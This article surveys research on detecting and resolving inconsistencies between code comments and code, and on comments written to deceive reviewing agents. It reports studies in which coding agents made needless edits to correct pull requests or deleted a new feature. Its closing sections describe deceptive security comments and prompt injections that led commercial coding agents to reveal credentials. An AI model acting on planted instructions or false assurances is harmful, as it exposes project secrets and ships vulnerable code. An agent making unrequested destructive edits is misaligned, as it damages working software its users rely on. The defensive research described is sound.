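Half of the examples in these datasets are inconsistent, far more than we would expect in most projects. The inconsistent examples are also artificial. Each pairs the old comment with the new code from a commit that changed both, so the two never appeared together in the project.

Xu and colleagues ran C4RLLaMA post hoc on 500 documented Java functions as they appear in popular projects. It flagged all 500 as mismatched, but only 8% of the sample of warnings the researchers checked by hand were right, compared with 83% of its warnings on JITDATA.

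C4RLLaMA, which was trained only on Java, did no better on the Linux kernel. Sun and colleagues checked 200 function mentions that their own tool had passed and found only two stale references that needed repair. Their figures imply that C4RLLaMA flagged 169 of the 200. Some of those comments may have been wrong in ways the researchers weren't looking for, but it's hard to believe that most were.

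Zhong et al. and Nguyen et al. tested their detectors only on the two balanced datasets, so we don't know how well their scores of around 90% would hold up in real projects.

### Separating omissions from errors

Prompting a general-purpose model without extra training can also produce a flood of warnings. In the just-in-time test by Rong and colleagues, GPT-4's scores imply that it flagged about 96% of the examples, although half were labeled "consistent". Xu and colleagues tried ordinary prompts on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects. Depending on the prompt and the programming language, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90% to 97% of the functions, and the newer GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%.

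Many of these warnings were about omissions. Documentation is supposed to be shorter than the code, but a model asked for "any inconsistencies or information mismatches" tends to flag whatever the documentation leaves out. In the text-recognition program Tesseract, for example, the model flagged a function's documentation for not mentioning that the function moves to the start of a list before reading from it, which callers don't need to know.

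DocPrism, the detector that Xu and colleagues built, lets the model report omissions and then discards them. It gives Llama 3.1 70B a function, its documentation and a form to fill in:

1. Summarise the documentation.
2. Summarise the code.
3. Say whether the documentation describes anything that the code doesn't do, and if so, quote it and explain.
4. Say whether the code correctly implements the documentation, and if not, quote the conflicting passages and explain.
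5. Say whether the code does anything that the documentation doesn't mention, and if so, quote it and explain.

An ordinary program then deletes the answers to step 5 and shows the rest to a developer, with the conflicting passages highlighted. If the shop's comment were a docstring, step 4 should pick out "50%" and `0.60`. Step 5 might produce a note that the function returns smaller rates unchanged, and the program would delete that note.

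The researchers compared several prompts on 52 Python functions that they had already labelled by hand.

| Method | Functions flagged | Flagged functions with a real mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 94% | 12% |
| Definitions of the three categories, quoted evidence, and an instruction not to report omissions | 98% | 12% |
| The same definitions and evidence, but the model labels each finding and a program deletes the omissions | 48% | 20% |
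| DocPrism | 14% | 71% |

Telling the model to leave out omissions didn't work. Having it label each finding worked better, but it labelled some omissions as contradictions, so the program kept them. DocPrism's form has a separate question for each category, so the model doesn't have to recall the definitions.

The drop from 98% to 14% is from 51 functions to 7. The figures fit a test set with only six real mismatches, of which DocPrism found five. (The paper reports a recall of 71%, but its F1 and accuracy match five out of six, or 83%.) One more error would noticeably change these percentages.

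In the more informative test, on all 1,991 functions, DocPrism flagged 337 (17%), and the researchers confirmed a mismatch in 211 of those, a precision of 0.63. Precision ranged from 0.56 for C++ to 0.70 for TypeScript. The researchers didn't check the functions that DocPrism passed, so its recall is unknown, but at least 211 of the 1,991 functions, or about 11%, disagreed with their documentation. In one, the documentation says the function returns the highest index plus one, but the code returns the highest index.

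Each DocPrism warning can contain several findings, and 256 of the 608 findings were wrong. In 48% of the wrong ones, the model had misinterpreted the code or the documentation. In another 35%, it lacked information about what some other function did. For example, a function in the Requests library has the docstring "Pretty-print the bug information as JSON" and prints the result of calling `info()`. The model didn't have the code for `info()` and flagged that it might not return bug information.

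An agent could settle that doubt by opening the other function. The researchers often had to do the same, and spent 5 to 15 minutes on each flagged function.

Rong and colleagues may have made a similar mistake in one of their examples. According to its comment, a Java method returns −1 if a line number is unknown, but the code only returns a stored value. They call this inconsistent under any explanation, but the comment is correct if the rest of the class stores −1 for unknown lines.

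### Searching the rest of the project

*READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) gives the detector access to the whole project. READU checks README files, tutorials and similar documents, not code comments, but its false alarms are relevant to both. It runs as commits are made, and a model first discards those that are unlikely to make a document wrong. In the test, this left 1,804 of 6,000 commits. One agent then searches the project for contradictions, while another checks outside facts such as links and package versions. A model filters their alerts, and another agent writes repairs for those that remain.

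READU reported 244 real errors and 81 false alarms, for a precision of 75%. Without the judge, it reported 275 real errors and 180 false alarms. The table shows the causes of the 81 false alarms, with invented examples using comments in the shop's code.

| Cause | False alarms | Invented equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The problem existed before the commit | 32 | The comment was already wrong when the agent made its edit |
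| The model misread the code or its context | 18 | It overlooks another function that has already capped the rate at 50% |
| The documentation was deliberately incomplete | 14 | A comment names two kinds of discount as examples, and the code has five |
| The difference was harmless | 12 | The comment says "half price" and the code says `0.50` |
| The outside evidence was wrong | 5 | The detector relies on an old pricing page |

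The warnings in the first group count as false positives only because READU looks for errors that the latest commit introduced. They would still be useful to an agent checking whether a document is accurate. If all 32 described real errors, precision for that purpose would be 85%.

DocPrism's fifth question addresses the problem of deliberately incomplete documentation, which searching the whole project doesn't remove. READU did worst on the React library, where it reported 3 real errors and 11 false alarms, partly because it treated illustrative documentation as if it should be complete.

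A developer interviewed for *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) would accept a tool if two-thirds to three-quarters of its output was right. READU's 75% meets that one person's standard, while DocPrism's 63% falls slightly short.

### What happens when most comments are right

A detector's precision also depends on the share of comments that are wrong (the base rate). In a hypothetical project with 1,000 comments, 50 of them wrong, a detector that flags 80% of the wrong comments and 10% of the correct ones would flag 40 wrong comments and 95 correct ones. Its precision would be about 30%.

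| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comments | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct comments | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings are right, a precision of about 30%. In general, if b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of correct comments that the detector flags, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

With the same r and f, precision would be 89% if half the comments were wrong, as in the balanced datasets, but about 7% if only 1% were. A detector that scores well on a balanced benchmark can therefore be wrong about most of the comments it flags in a well-kept project.

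The hypothetical 10% false-alarm rate is realistic. Judging by their published scores, CCISolver flagged about 10% of the consistent comments in CCIBench, and Nguyen and colleagues' method flagged about 6%. If 5% of comments were wrong and these rates stayed the same, fewer than half of the warnings from Nguyen and colleagues' method would be right, even though its F1 score is 93%.

If an agent runs the detector on every comment in the invented project, a warning raises the chance that a comment is wrong from 5% to 30%. That justifies a closer look, but the comment is still probably right. An agent that rewrote every flagged comment would risk spoiling 95 correct ones to repair 40 wrong ones, and changing the code to match the comments could break working software. When the detector gives no warning, the chance that the comment is wrong falls to about 1%, though ten wrong comments would still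 go unnoticed across the project.

Agents may be too ready to act on a suspicion. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked agents to review and fix five correct pull requests. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 16 of 25 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in all 25, and Fable 5.1 in 20. In its other five runs, Fable 5.1 deleted the new feature. When the agents also had an external checker, which correctly reported no problems, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. The experiment didn't include false warnings, but agents that follow a checker this closely might follow its mistakes too.

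An agent can get more reliable warnings from the same detector by choosing which comments to check. Suppose 20% of the comments that haven't been edited since their code last changed are wrong. With the same recall and false-alarm rate as before, two-thirds of the warnings about these comments would be right.

A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, because the same model may repeat its mistake when it rereads the comment. *CASCADE* (2026), for example, uses the results of tests derived from the documentation.

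## Can program analysis and tests show which of the two is wrong?

A tool that finds a mismatch between a comment and its code still has to work out which is wrong. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) states the problem in its subtitle, "Bugs or Bad Comments?" Either the code has a bug, or the comment is wrong and may lead the next programmer to introduce one.

Two of their examples look almost the same. In the Linux kernel, a comment tells callers of a function to hold a lock, which stops two parts of a program from using the same data at once. One caller didn't take the lock, and the Linux developers confirmed a bug and fixed the code. In Mozilla's code, a similar comment requires a lock that the calling code releases just before the call, but a Mozilla developer replied, "I should have removed that comment".

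### Counting how much of the code follows the comment

iComment was built before language models could interpret ordinary prose, so it handles only comments about locks and function calls. It looks for sentences with words such as "must" or "should". A classifier trained on hand-labelled comments then matches each sentence to a template, such as "the caller must hold lock L before entering function F". The tool fills in the lock and function names, traces the possible paths through the program, and counts how many places follow the rule and how many break it.

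These counts also suggest which side is wrong. If s places follow the rule and v places break it, the rule's support is s / (s + v).

| Places that follow the rule | Places that break it | Support | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | A bug in the one exception |
| 6 | 4 | 60% | Unclear, so no report |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | A bad comment |

Under the researchers' example thresholds, support of at least 80% suggests a bug and support below 25% suggests a bad comment. In doubtful cases, the researchers lean towards blaming the comment, because code has usually been tested and comments can't be.

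The method assumes that most of the code is right, which is reasonable for a lock that dozens of functions use. It would help little with the shop's discount function, because only one line sets the limit.

iComment reported 98 mismatches in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, of which 38 were false alarms. Tan and colleagues classified the other 60, described earlier, as 33 bugs and 27 bad comments. Developers had confirmed only 19 of these (12 bugs and 7 bad comments), and the researchers used their best judgement to classify the remaining 41.

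### Turning a comment into a test

*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) checks comments by running the code. The tool reads Javadoc comments about `null`, a value that means "no object". If a word such as "not" or "never" appears within three words of "null" in a parameter's description, the tool infers that the method should raise an error when that parameter is `null`. A second program then calls the methods with random inputs, including `null`, and compares the results with these inferences.

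In the date library JodaTime, for example, one comment described a parameter as "not null", but the method accepted `null` without an error. The developers changed the comment. However, "not null" can also mean that callers must never pass `null` and that the method's behavior is undefined if they do. Under that reading, the test would fail even though the comment and the code were both right. The researchers chose the stricter reading, that the method must raise an error, because they were testing libraries, whose callers can't be relied on to pass valid arguments.

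The tool found 29 real inconsistencies in seven Java projects and raised 39 false alarms. Developers had fixed five of the inconsistencies when the paper appeared, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code. Slides for a talk on *@tComment* (2012) list 28 inconsistencies and 12 fixes instead.

### Testing comments written by models

Language models made it possible to write tests from a much wider range of comments. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, first measured how often models' own comments were wrong by having three models describe 180 Java methods. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained an inaccurate statement, compared with a third of GPT-3.5's and at least half of StarCoder's. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

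The researchers then tried nine existing methods, including four detectors that compare comments with code, on 141 of GPT-3.5's comments. None gave significantly different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments. A sample of 141 could be too small to reveal a weak relationship, but a detector that worked well should have produced a significant difference.

Their alternative, "document testing", gives the model a method's comment, name and parameters but not its body, so the model can't copy the expected results from the code. The model lists testable claims in the form "when this happens, the method does that" and writes three tests for each. In one case, a test failed because the method raised an error for an unknown column instead of returning `null`, as described in its comment.

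A failed test may itself be wrong, so the researchers combine the results using Bayes' rule. Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the lower probability that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. Then

odds after testing = odds before × (p₁ / p₂)^passes × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂))^failures

If p₁ were 0.8 and p₂ were 0.6, each pass would multiply the odds that the comment is accurate by 1.33, and each failure would halve them. Three passes and one failure would raise the odds by only about 19%.

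This formula treats the tests as independent, but they often have the same flaw. For one correct comment, nearly all the tests failed because they needed a data file that didn't exist.

In the experiment, the method worked best when failures counted far more than passes, because one false statement makes a comment inaccurate even if the rest is true. One cut-off would have removed 46% of the comments that misdescribed the code's behaviour, but also 28% of the accurate ones. This result is modest, but better than that of any of the nine existing methods.

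It was easier here than in most projects to decide whether the comment or the code was wrong, because the models had written the comments from the code. Still, running the code couldn't expose every error. One generated comment said that a method accepted any compression format in a list, but the developers' own comment named only four supported formats. Neither the method nor its class showed that restriction. Kang and colleagues note that such statements about intention are difficult to check without asking a developer.

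### How Cascade limits false alarms

*CASCADE* (July 2026) presents a tool that adds a second check to filter out bad tests. The tool works on documentation attached to a function and has versions for Java, C# and Rust.

1. A model lists the behaviours that the documentation describes and writes a test for each.
2. Cascade runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, or still don't compile after three attempts at repair, it reports nothing.
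3. If any test fails, the model receives the class with the function's body removed and writes a new body from the documentation.
4. Cascade runs the same tests on the new version.
5. It reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

Suppose the shop's comment were a docstring and a Python version of Cascade existed. The model would probably turn "never more than 50%" into a new function that returns `min(rate, 0.50)`. The table shows how three possible tests would turn out.

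| Test | Existing code | New code | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input of 0.55 returns 0.50 | Fails (returns 0.55) | Passes | The docstring and the code disagree |
| An input of 0.30 returns 0.30 | Passes | Passes | Nothing about the conflict |
| An input of 0.55 raises an error | Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong |

The first test would be enough for Cascade to report a problem. But if the model had mistakenly written a function that always returns 0.50, the second test would pass on the existing code and fail on the new function. Cascade would then treat the new function as unreliable and report nothing.

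The second check reduced false alarms but also found fewer mismatches in an experiment on 71 Java methods with incorrect documentation and the same 71 methods after developers had corrected the documentation. With only the first round of tests, Cascade found 41 of the mismatches and raised 27 false alarms. With the second check, it found 15 and raised two false alarms, a precision of 88% and a recall of 21%. Both false alarms came from gaps in the documentation, which the model had filled with the same wrong assumption in the test and in the new code.

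Precision fell when the researchers added more correct documentation, as expected from the base-rate calculation. The table compares Cascade on the same data with C4RLLaMA, which only reads the text.

| Method | Precision, half of the pairs mismatched | Precision, one in ten mismatched | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4RLLaMA, one line of documentation at a time | 53% | 13% | 41% |
| Cascade | 88% | 39% | 21% |

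Cascade was the more precise of the two, but most of its warnings were still wrong in the more realistic setting, and it missed about four mismatches in five. Often the tests didn't compile or lacked an input that would reveal the conflict. An agent therefore shouldn't take the lack of a warning from Cascade as evidence that a comment is right.

The researchers also ran earlier versions of Cascade, mostly with a weaker model, on current open-source projects. In the nine projects they list, Cascade found 30 real inconsistencies and raised 44 false alarms. They considered 17 of the 30 too minor to report. Of the 13 they reported, 10 have since been fixed.

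Three of these cases needed different repairs:

- In Apache Commons Lang, the documentation described a text comparison as case-insensitive, but the code distinguished capitals from lower-case letters. The developers corrected one word of the documentation.
- In Bogus, which generates test data, a function was supposed to return a random number between any two limits, but it crashed for some very large ones. The fault was in the code.
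- In RustQuant, a finance library, a function that set a value returned the difference between the old and new values. The documentation didn't mention this, so it needed an addition.

Running the code was particularly useful in the first case because the comparison took place in another function. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini directly whether the documentation was inconsistent with the code, the model usually answered no.

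### Starting from the comment or from the code

Some tools assume from the start that one side is right. *Detecting Code-Comment Inconsistencies in Smart Contracts by Combining LLM and Program Analysis*, presented at the FSE 2026 conference, treats comments as a specification that the code may violate. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, so unintended behaviour can be costly.

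*Detecting Code-Comment Inconsistencies in Smart Contracts by Combining LLM and Program Analysis* presents SmartComment, a tool that has a language model imitate a discussion between a code reviewer and a developer. Program analysis supplies relevant comments and code from elsewhere in the contract. To confirm a suspected mismatch, the tool creates variants of the program and compares them. SmartComment found 203 valid inconsistencies in 1,000 real contracts, with a precision of 79.9%. Adding program analysis raised its F1 from 58.7% to 81.3%.

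An earlier tool, *SmartCoCo*, reported 4,732 inconsistencies in 1,745 contracts, with a precision of over 79% on a hand-labelled sample of 439. In both studies, an inconsistency counts as valid if the comment and the code really disagree, whether or not the code is at fault.

Zhang and colleagues had already combined a language model with program analysis in RustC4, a tool for Rust. *CASCADE* describes RustC4 as adding Rust-specific static checks to the model's reasoning. These checks give the model's interpretation of a comment some support from the code, but if the comment and the code conflict, the checks alone can't show which one the developers intended.

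Documentary, a tool by Eghbali and colleagues, takes the opposite approach from SmartComment. It rewrites docstrings until a model can rebuild the code from them. When the model compares the rebuilt function body with the existing one, the prompt labels the existing body the "correct implementation", so the tool treats any difference as a fault in the docstring.

The model would probably write a body with a limit of 0.50 from the shop function's docstring, "never more than 50%". It should then notice that the existing body has 0.60, and Documentary would change the docstring to match that body. If the real limit is 50%, this change would remove the only evidence of the bug from the current file.

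The comparison is also less reliable than running tests. Documentary relies on the model's judgement because suitable test inputs aren't always available. When it classified a docstring as equivalent to the code, the projects' tests supported that conclusion in only 66.4% of cases.

A docstring can contain a false statement that has no effect on the rebuilt code. For one web-server function, Documentary wrote that an unset list of permitted websites becomes empty, "allowing all origins". Code outside the function determines whether an empty list has that effect, so a model could rebuild the function perfectly even if the docstring is wrong about security.

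The table shows what each approach would do with the discount function if it could handle the comment.

| Approach | Assumption about which side is wrong | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| iComment | The side that disagrees with most of the related code | None, because only one line sets the limit |
| Zhong and colleagues' CCISolver | The comment | Change 50% to 60% |
| Documentary | The docstring | Change 50% to 60% |
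| SmartComment | The code | Flag 0.60 as a possible error |
| Xu and colleagues' DocPrism | None | Report the disagreement |
| Cascade | None | Report the disagreement and supply a failing test |

If an agent doesn't know the intended limit, the last two responses are the safest. The others are right only if their assumptions happen to fit this function.

### What a failing test proves

Suppose an agent runs `assert allowed_discount(0.55) == 0.50` and the assertion fails. If the test expresses the comment correctly and nothing else has gone wrong, the agent has shown that the comment and the code disagree for an input of 0.55, but it still doesn't know whether the finance department wants a limit of 50% or 60%.

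Cascade's model writes both the new function and the test from the same comment, so the function is not independent evidence that the existing code is wrong. If the comment is stale, the new function will have the old limit and pass a test that expects it. Passing the test makes it more likely that Cascade has understood the comment, but not that the comment is right.

Tests based on the code have the same weakness in reverse, because they only confirm what the code already does.

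### What else could decide

An agent needs evidence from somewhere other than the comment and the line it describes. The table lists some possible sources. "Advice" means the idea is sensible, but the studies discussed here didn't test it as a way to decide whether the comment or the code is wrong.

| Evidence | What it might show in the shop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Callers and related code | The checkout form also stops at 50% | Tested by iComment, but only for rules about locks and calls |
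| Existing tests | An old test expects 0.60 for an input of 0.70 | Advice |
| Change history | Someone deliberately raised the limit from 50% to 60% | Advice |
| Asking the developer | The finance department still wants 50% | Used in several studies to settle real cases |

Callers can be misleading if someone copied the same mistake into them. An existing test is good evidence if someone wrote it from the finance department's rules, but not if an agent generated it from the current code. The agent can look in the project's history for signs of how the test was written.

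The history may also explain the mismatch. A commit that changes 0.50 to 0.60 with the message "Raise discount cap for summer sale" would strongly suggest that the comment is stale. A message such as "Tidy up" would not show which figure is right. If the comment and the 0.60 first appeared in the same commit, the comment never matched the code, and one of the two figures was probably a mistake.

An agent should also consider where the comment came from. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* found that comments generated from buggy code didn't help models repair the code and could mislead them. If a model wrote the shop's comment by summarising the function, the comment isn't independent evidence of what the developers wanted.

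Developers' answers don't establish whether the comment or the code is usually wrong. Most of the iComment cases they confirmed were bugs in the code, whereas most of the first @tComment fixes changed the comment. Both samples are small and include only cases that developers chose to answer, so they may not represent mismatches in general.

Developers can also be slow to reply, or disagree that there is a problem. When the @tComment paper appeared, 11 of the 16 inconsistencies its researchers had reported were still unfixed. In one of Cascade's cases, maintainers argued that a hash function could depart slightly from its documentation because it still met Java's general requirements.

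With a failing test, an agent can ask a question that is easier to answer than whether a comment is out of date. It could tell the shop's developer that a request for a 55% discount currently succeeds, although the comment gives a maximum of 50%, and ask which limit is correct. Until the developer answers, the agent should leave both figures unchanged unless other evidence clearly shows which is correct.

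## How well do agents withstand comments written to deceive them?

Someone can deceive an agent by falsely claiming in a comment that the code is safe, or by planting an instruction that the agent's user never gave. Suppose an outsider sends the online shop a change that lets customers set their own discount rate. If the outsider adds a comment falsely stating that the checkout form validates the rate, a reviewing agent might approve the change. The outsider might instead write a comment telling the agent to do something unrelated to discounts, such as copying the shop's passwords.

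The agent can test the assurance by opening the checkout form, but it can't check the instruction that way. Obeying the instruction could also do more harm than believing the assurance, because the agent could take any action its tools allow instead of just writing a bad review.

### A hundred programs with known flaws

Thornton's February 2026 study tested comments that falsely claim code is safe. It assumes an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who can write comments but can't change the reviewing model's prompt. Thornton wrote 100 short programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one known vulnerability, and made versions that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, others had accurate, neutral or misleading comments, and the main adversarial version had comments meant to persuade a reviewer that somebody had already dealt with the flaw.

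Eight models reviewed the programs, for 9,366 evaluations. The table compares the uncommented and adversarial versions under an ordinary review prompt. A flaw counts as lost if the model found it only without the comments, and as gained if the model found it only with them.

| Model | Found, no comments | Found, adversarial comments | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
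| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The share of flaws that a model missed changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points, so detection moved between about four points down and five points up. None of the changes was statistically significant. Thornton used McNemar's exact test, which sets aside the programs with the same result in both versions and asks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. DeepSeek Chat's result changed on six programs, with one flaw lost and five gained. Six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven with probability

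2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22

This was the strongest evidence of an effect for any of the eight models, and it pointed towards better detection.

The difference between models was much larger than the effect of the comments. The three open models at the bottom of the table missed 28% to 47% of the flaws even in uncommented code. Some flaws were hard for nearly every model. Even with no comments, four of the five commercial models missed a flaw that leaks a secret through the time a program takes to run.

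Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of adversarial comment on 30 of the programs. Compared with each program's own uncommented version, these comments improved detection only very slightly. The improvement had first appeared to be 2 to 11 points because the 30 programs were easier than the rest. The elaborate comments hid no more flaws than the simple ones did, but this was a weak test because flaws that are easy to find are presumably harder to hide.

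### What the benchmark leaves open

The comments may have had an effect even where the result was not significant. If a model had stopped detecting five flaws out of 100 and detected no new ones, the test would have given a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet Thornton treats a five-point loss as large enough to matter in practice. Sonar Pro had only 75 usable comparisons, and a rough calculation from its seven changed results suggests that its true detection rate could have fallen by about ten points.

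Each model reviewed each version once under each prompt. Llama's result changed on 23 of the 100 programs, in almost equal numbers each way. A single run isn't enough to tell how many of those changes came from the comments and how many from randomness in the model's output.

The programs were also artificial. Most had 15 to 60 lines in a single file, so a reviewer had all the code it needed to find the flaw. In the shop, the code that contradicts a false assurance about the checkout form would be in a different file, which the reviewer might never open.

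An automatic rule counted a flaw as found if the model's reply contained any of a set of keywords. A comment that denies a flaw may well name it, so a model that just repeated the comment could get credit for a detection. Thornton looked for such cases by hand and found one among 14 replies to the elaborate comments, too few replies to give a reliable rate. The study also didn't measure false alarms, so a model that called every program vulnerable could have scored 100%.

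The most serious limitation is that Thornton wrote the comments in advance and never adapted them to a model. *ALIBI* (July 2026) studied attackers who did adapt their comments. It found that they usually deceived detectors, and that isolating or filtering comments helped more than warnings in the prompt.

A simple calculation shows why adaptation matters even when a typical comment fails. If each comment has a chance p of hiding a certain flaw, an attacker who can privately test k of them finds at least one that works with probability

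1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

provided the attempts are independent. With p at 5%, twenty attempts raise the chance to 64%. Thornton's result is therefore good news about an attacker with one try and no knowledge of the reviewer. It offers much less comfort to a project that uses a widely sold review tool, because an attacker can buy the same tool and practise on it.

Coding agents may also resist deception more easily when reviewing code than when writing it, and they often do both within one task. Thornton contrasts the results with HACKODE, a 2025 study in which planted text led coding assistants to produce vulnerable code in about 76% of attempts. A reviewer can check a comment against existing code, but an assistant that hasn't written the code yet may take the comment as a description of what to write.

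### Stripping comments, reading twice and adding hints

In a further 4,646 evaluations, Thornton tested four defences on four of the commercial models:

- **Comment stripping** removes all comments before the model reads the code.
- **Two-pass reading** reviews the code once with comments and once without, and keeps every flaw found in either pass.
- **Static-analysis hints** add the warnings of an ordinary security scanner to the prompt and ask the model to verify them.
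- **Suspicious-comment warnings** search the comments for typical deceptive patterns and alert the model to any matches.

The last column shows how many of 57 flaws missed without a defence each method recovered.

| Defence | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | Overall | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.5% | |
| Comment stripping | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 93.2% | 17 |
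| Two-pass reading | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 20 |
| Static-analysis hints | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 27 |
| Suspicious-comment warnings | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 0 |

The overall percentages make the defences look better than they were. Warnings about suspicious comments recovered none of the missed flaws, yet overall detection appears to rise from 92.5% to 95.1%. That can't happen on the same set of programs, so the defence runs must have covered an easier mix. There were also about 290 runs for each model and defence, against roughly 100 in the first row, which suggests the same. Counting recovered misses is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the static-analysis hints did best.

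Stripping comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%. Thornton blames the loss of helpful context and advises against stripping. But DeepSeek Chat also scored 89% on code that never had comments, so stripping only reversed a four-point gain that had coincided with adversarial comments and may have been chance. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 found more flaws after stripping. The better reason to keep comments is that some record contracts and reasons that appear nowhere in the code, a benefit this benchmark wasn't built to measure.

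Two-pass reading avoids that loss because the model still sees the comments in one of the passes. But it takes twice as much compute, and part of its benefit would come from any second pass, which gives the model another chance to notice a flaw. It also keeps the false alarms from both passes, because it keeps every finding.

Static-analysis hints require only one review, but the test favoured them. Thornton had confirmed that static-analysis tools could detect every flaw in the benchmark, which wouldn't be true of a real project. A hint also names the suspected flaw, so under the keyword rule even a reply that dismissed the hint could count as a detection.

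The simplest defence was a prompt telling the model to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the executable code. With the ordinary prompt, the five commercial models missed 14 flaws in the presence of adversarial comments that they had found without them. They missed 4 such flaws with the distrust prompt and 10 with a prompt that imposed a fixed review procedure. The drop from 14 to 4 is encouraging, but with the ordinary prompt the models also found 13 flaws that they had missed without the adversarial comments, so many of the 14 losses may have been random. A general warning could also make a model more suspicious of all code, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms, and nobody counted those.

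### When the reassurance comes from a tool

Static-analysis hints help only if the model handles wrong ones sensibly. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool*, using real C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix. A model had to flag the old version and clear the new one, so calling everything vulnerable would not earn a good score. Liu and Gao added notes about particular operations, such as whether the code checks an index before using it. Some notes were true, some were false assurances that a missing check existed, and some were false alarms about a check that was present.

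True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. Thornton did find a benefit, but all the programs in that study were vulnerable, so anything that made a model more likely to report a flaw improved its score.

False assurances did more damage than false alarms. One DeepSeek model detected 75% of vulnerable functions when the comments were true notes about the same operations, but only 64% when they were false assurances. In a follow-up with seven other models, four lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and sometimes they raised it.

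The models' replies suggest why. The DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. A note that a check is missing leads the model to look for the check and find it, while a note that the check exists gives it a reason to look elsewhere. When the researchers separately asked this model to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could usually tell that an assurance was false, but it often hadn't verified the claim during the review.

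Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% at first, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a difference that could be chance. A separate verification step worked more reliably. One call to the model checked every claim against the code, and the main review then received a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this step raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but this was not statistically clear.

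These notes were labelled as output from an analysis tool, and a model may trust that label more than it trusts a comment. But a comment marking something as already checked makes the same kind of claim. Liu and Gao's results are a reason to verify such a comment in a separate task, rather than rely on the model to stay sceptical while it reviews everything else.

Reassurance outside the code can have a similar effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code fixed and varied the description of its author, the wording of the task or an earlier verdict. All eight models changed some of their answers. Task wording had the largest average effect and the description of the author the smallest. The changes mostly affected how readily the models reported a flaw, without making them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. In a simulated attack,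 prompts that told the model to ignore such context failed to protect it.

### Instructions aimed at the agent

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed that planted text could redirect Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how the agents could reveal credentials such as access keys. The text was in the titles of GitHub pull requests, in issues (bug reports or feature requests) and in the discussion below them. GitHub calls the messages in these discussions "comments", but they are not comments in source files.

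All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and removed one tool from its agent, but according to Guan the agent still had broader access than a security review needs. Google added warnings to its agent's prompt but left the tools unchanged. GitHub classified the problem as a known design limitation.

Such attacks appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and discussion messages on GitHub for text that the website hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half addressed an agent run by the project itself, and the most common aim was to steal its secrets. The search covered only hidden text and excluded source code, so the true number of attacks must be higher.

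The researchers then replayed the 43 attacks against five models, using simulated tools that ran no real commands. Four models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 8 of the 43 (19%). A small, fast model like Luna is an obvious choice for an agent that has to read every new issue. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate task undone.

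No model followed an attack after the researchers removed the hidden text. But attacks made up only 2% of the hidden messages to agents that they found in issues, pull requests and discussions. Two thirds of the messages came from projects coordinating their own agents, so removing all hidden text would break much legitimate work. Nakibly and Babo suggest removing it only when someone outside the project wrote it.

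Instructions inside project files are closer to source comments. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured how often attacks using these instructions succeeded while an agent ran a project's tests or set up its working environment, and how often the agent raised an alert.

| Agent and model | Test file: succeeded | Test file: alert | Configuration file: succeeded | Configuration file: alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
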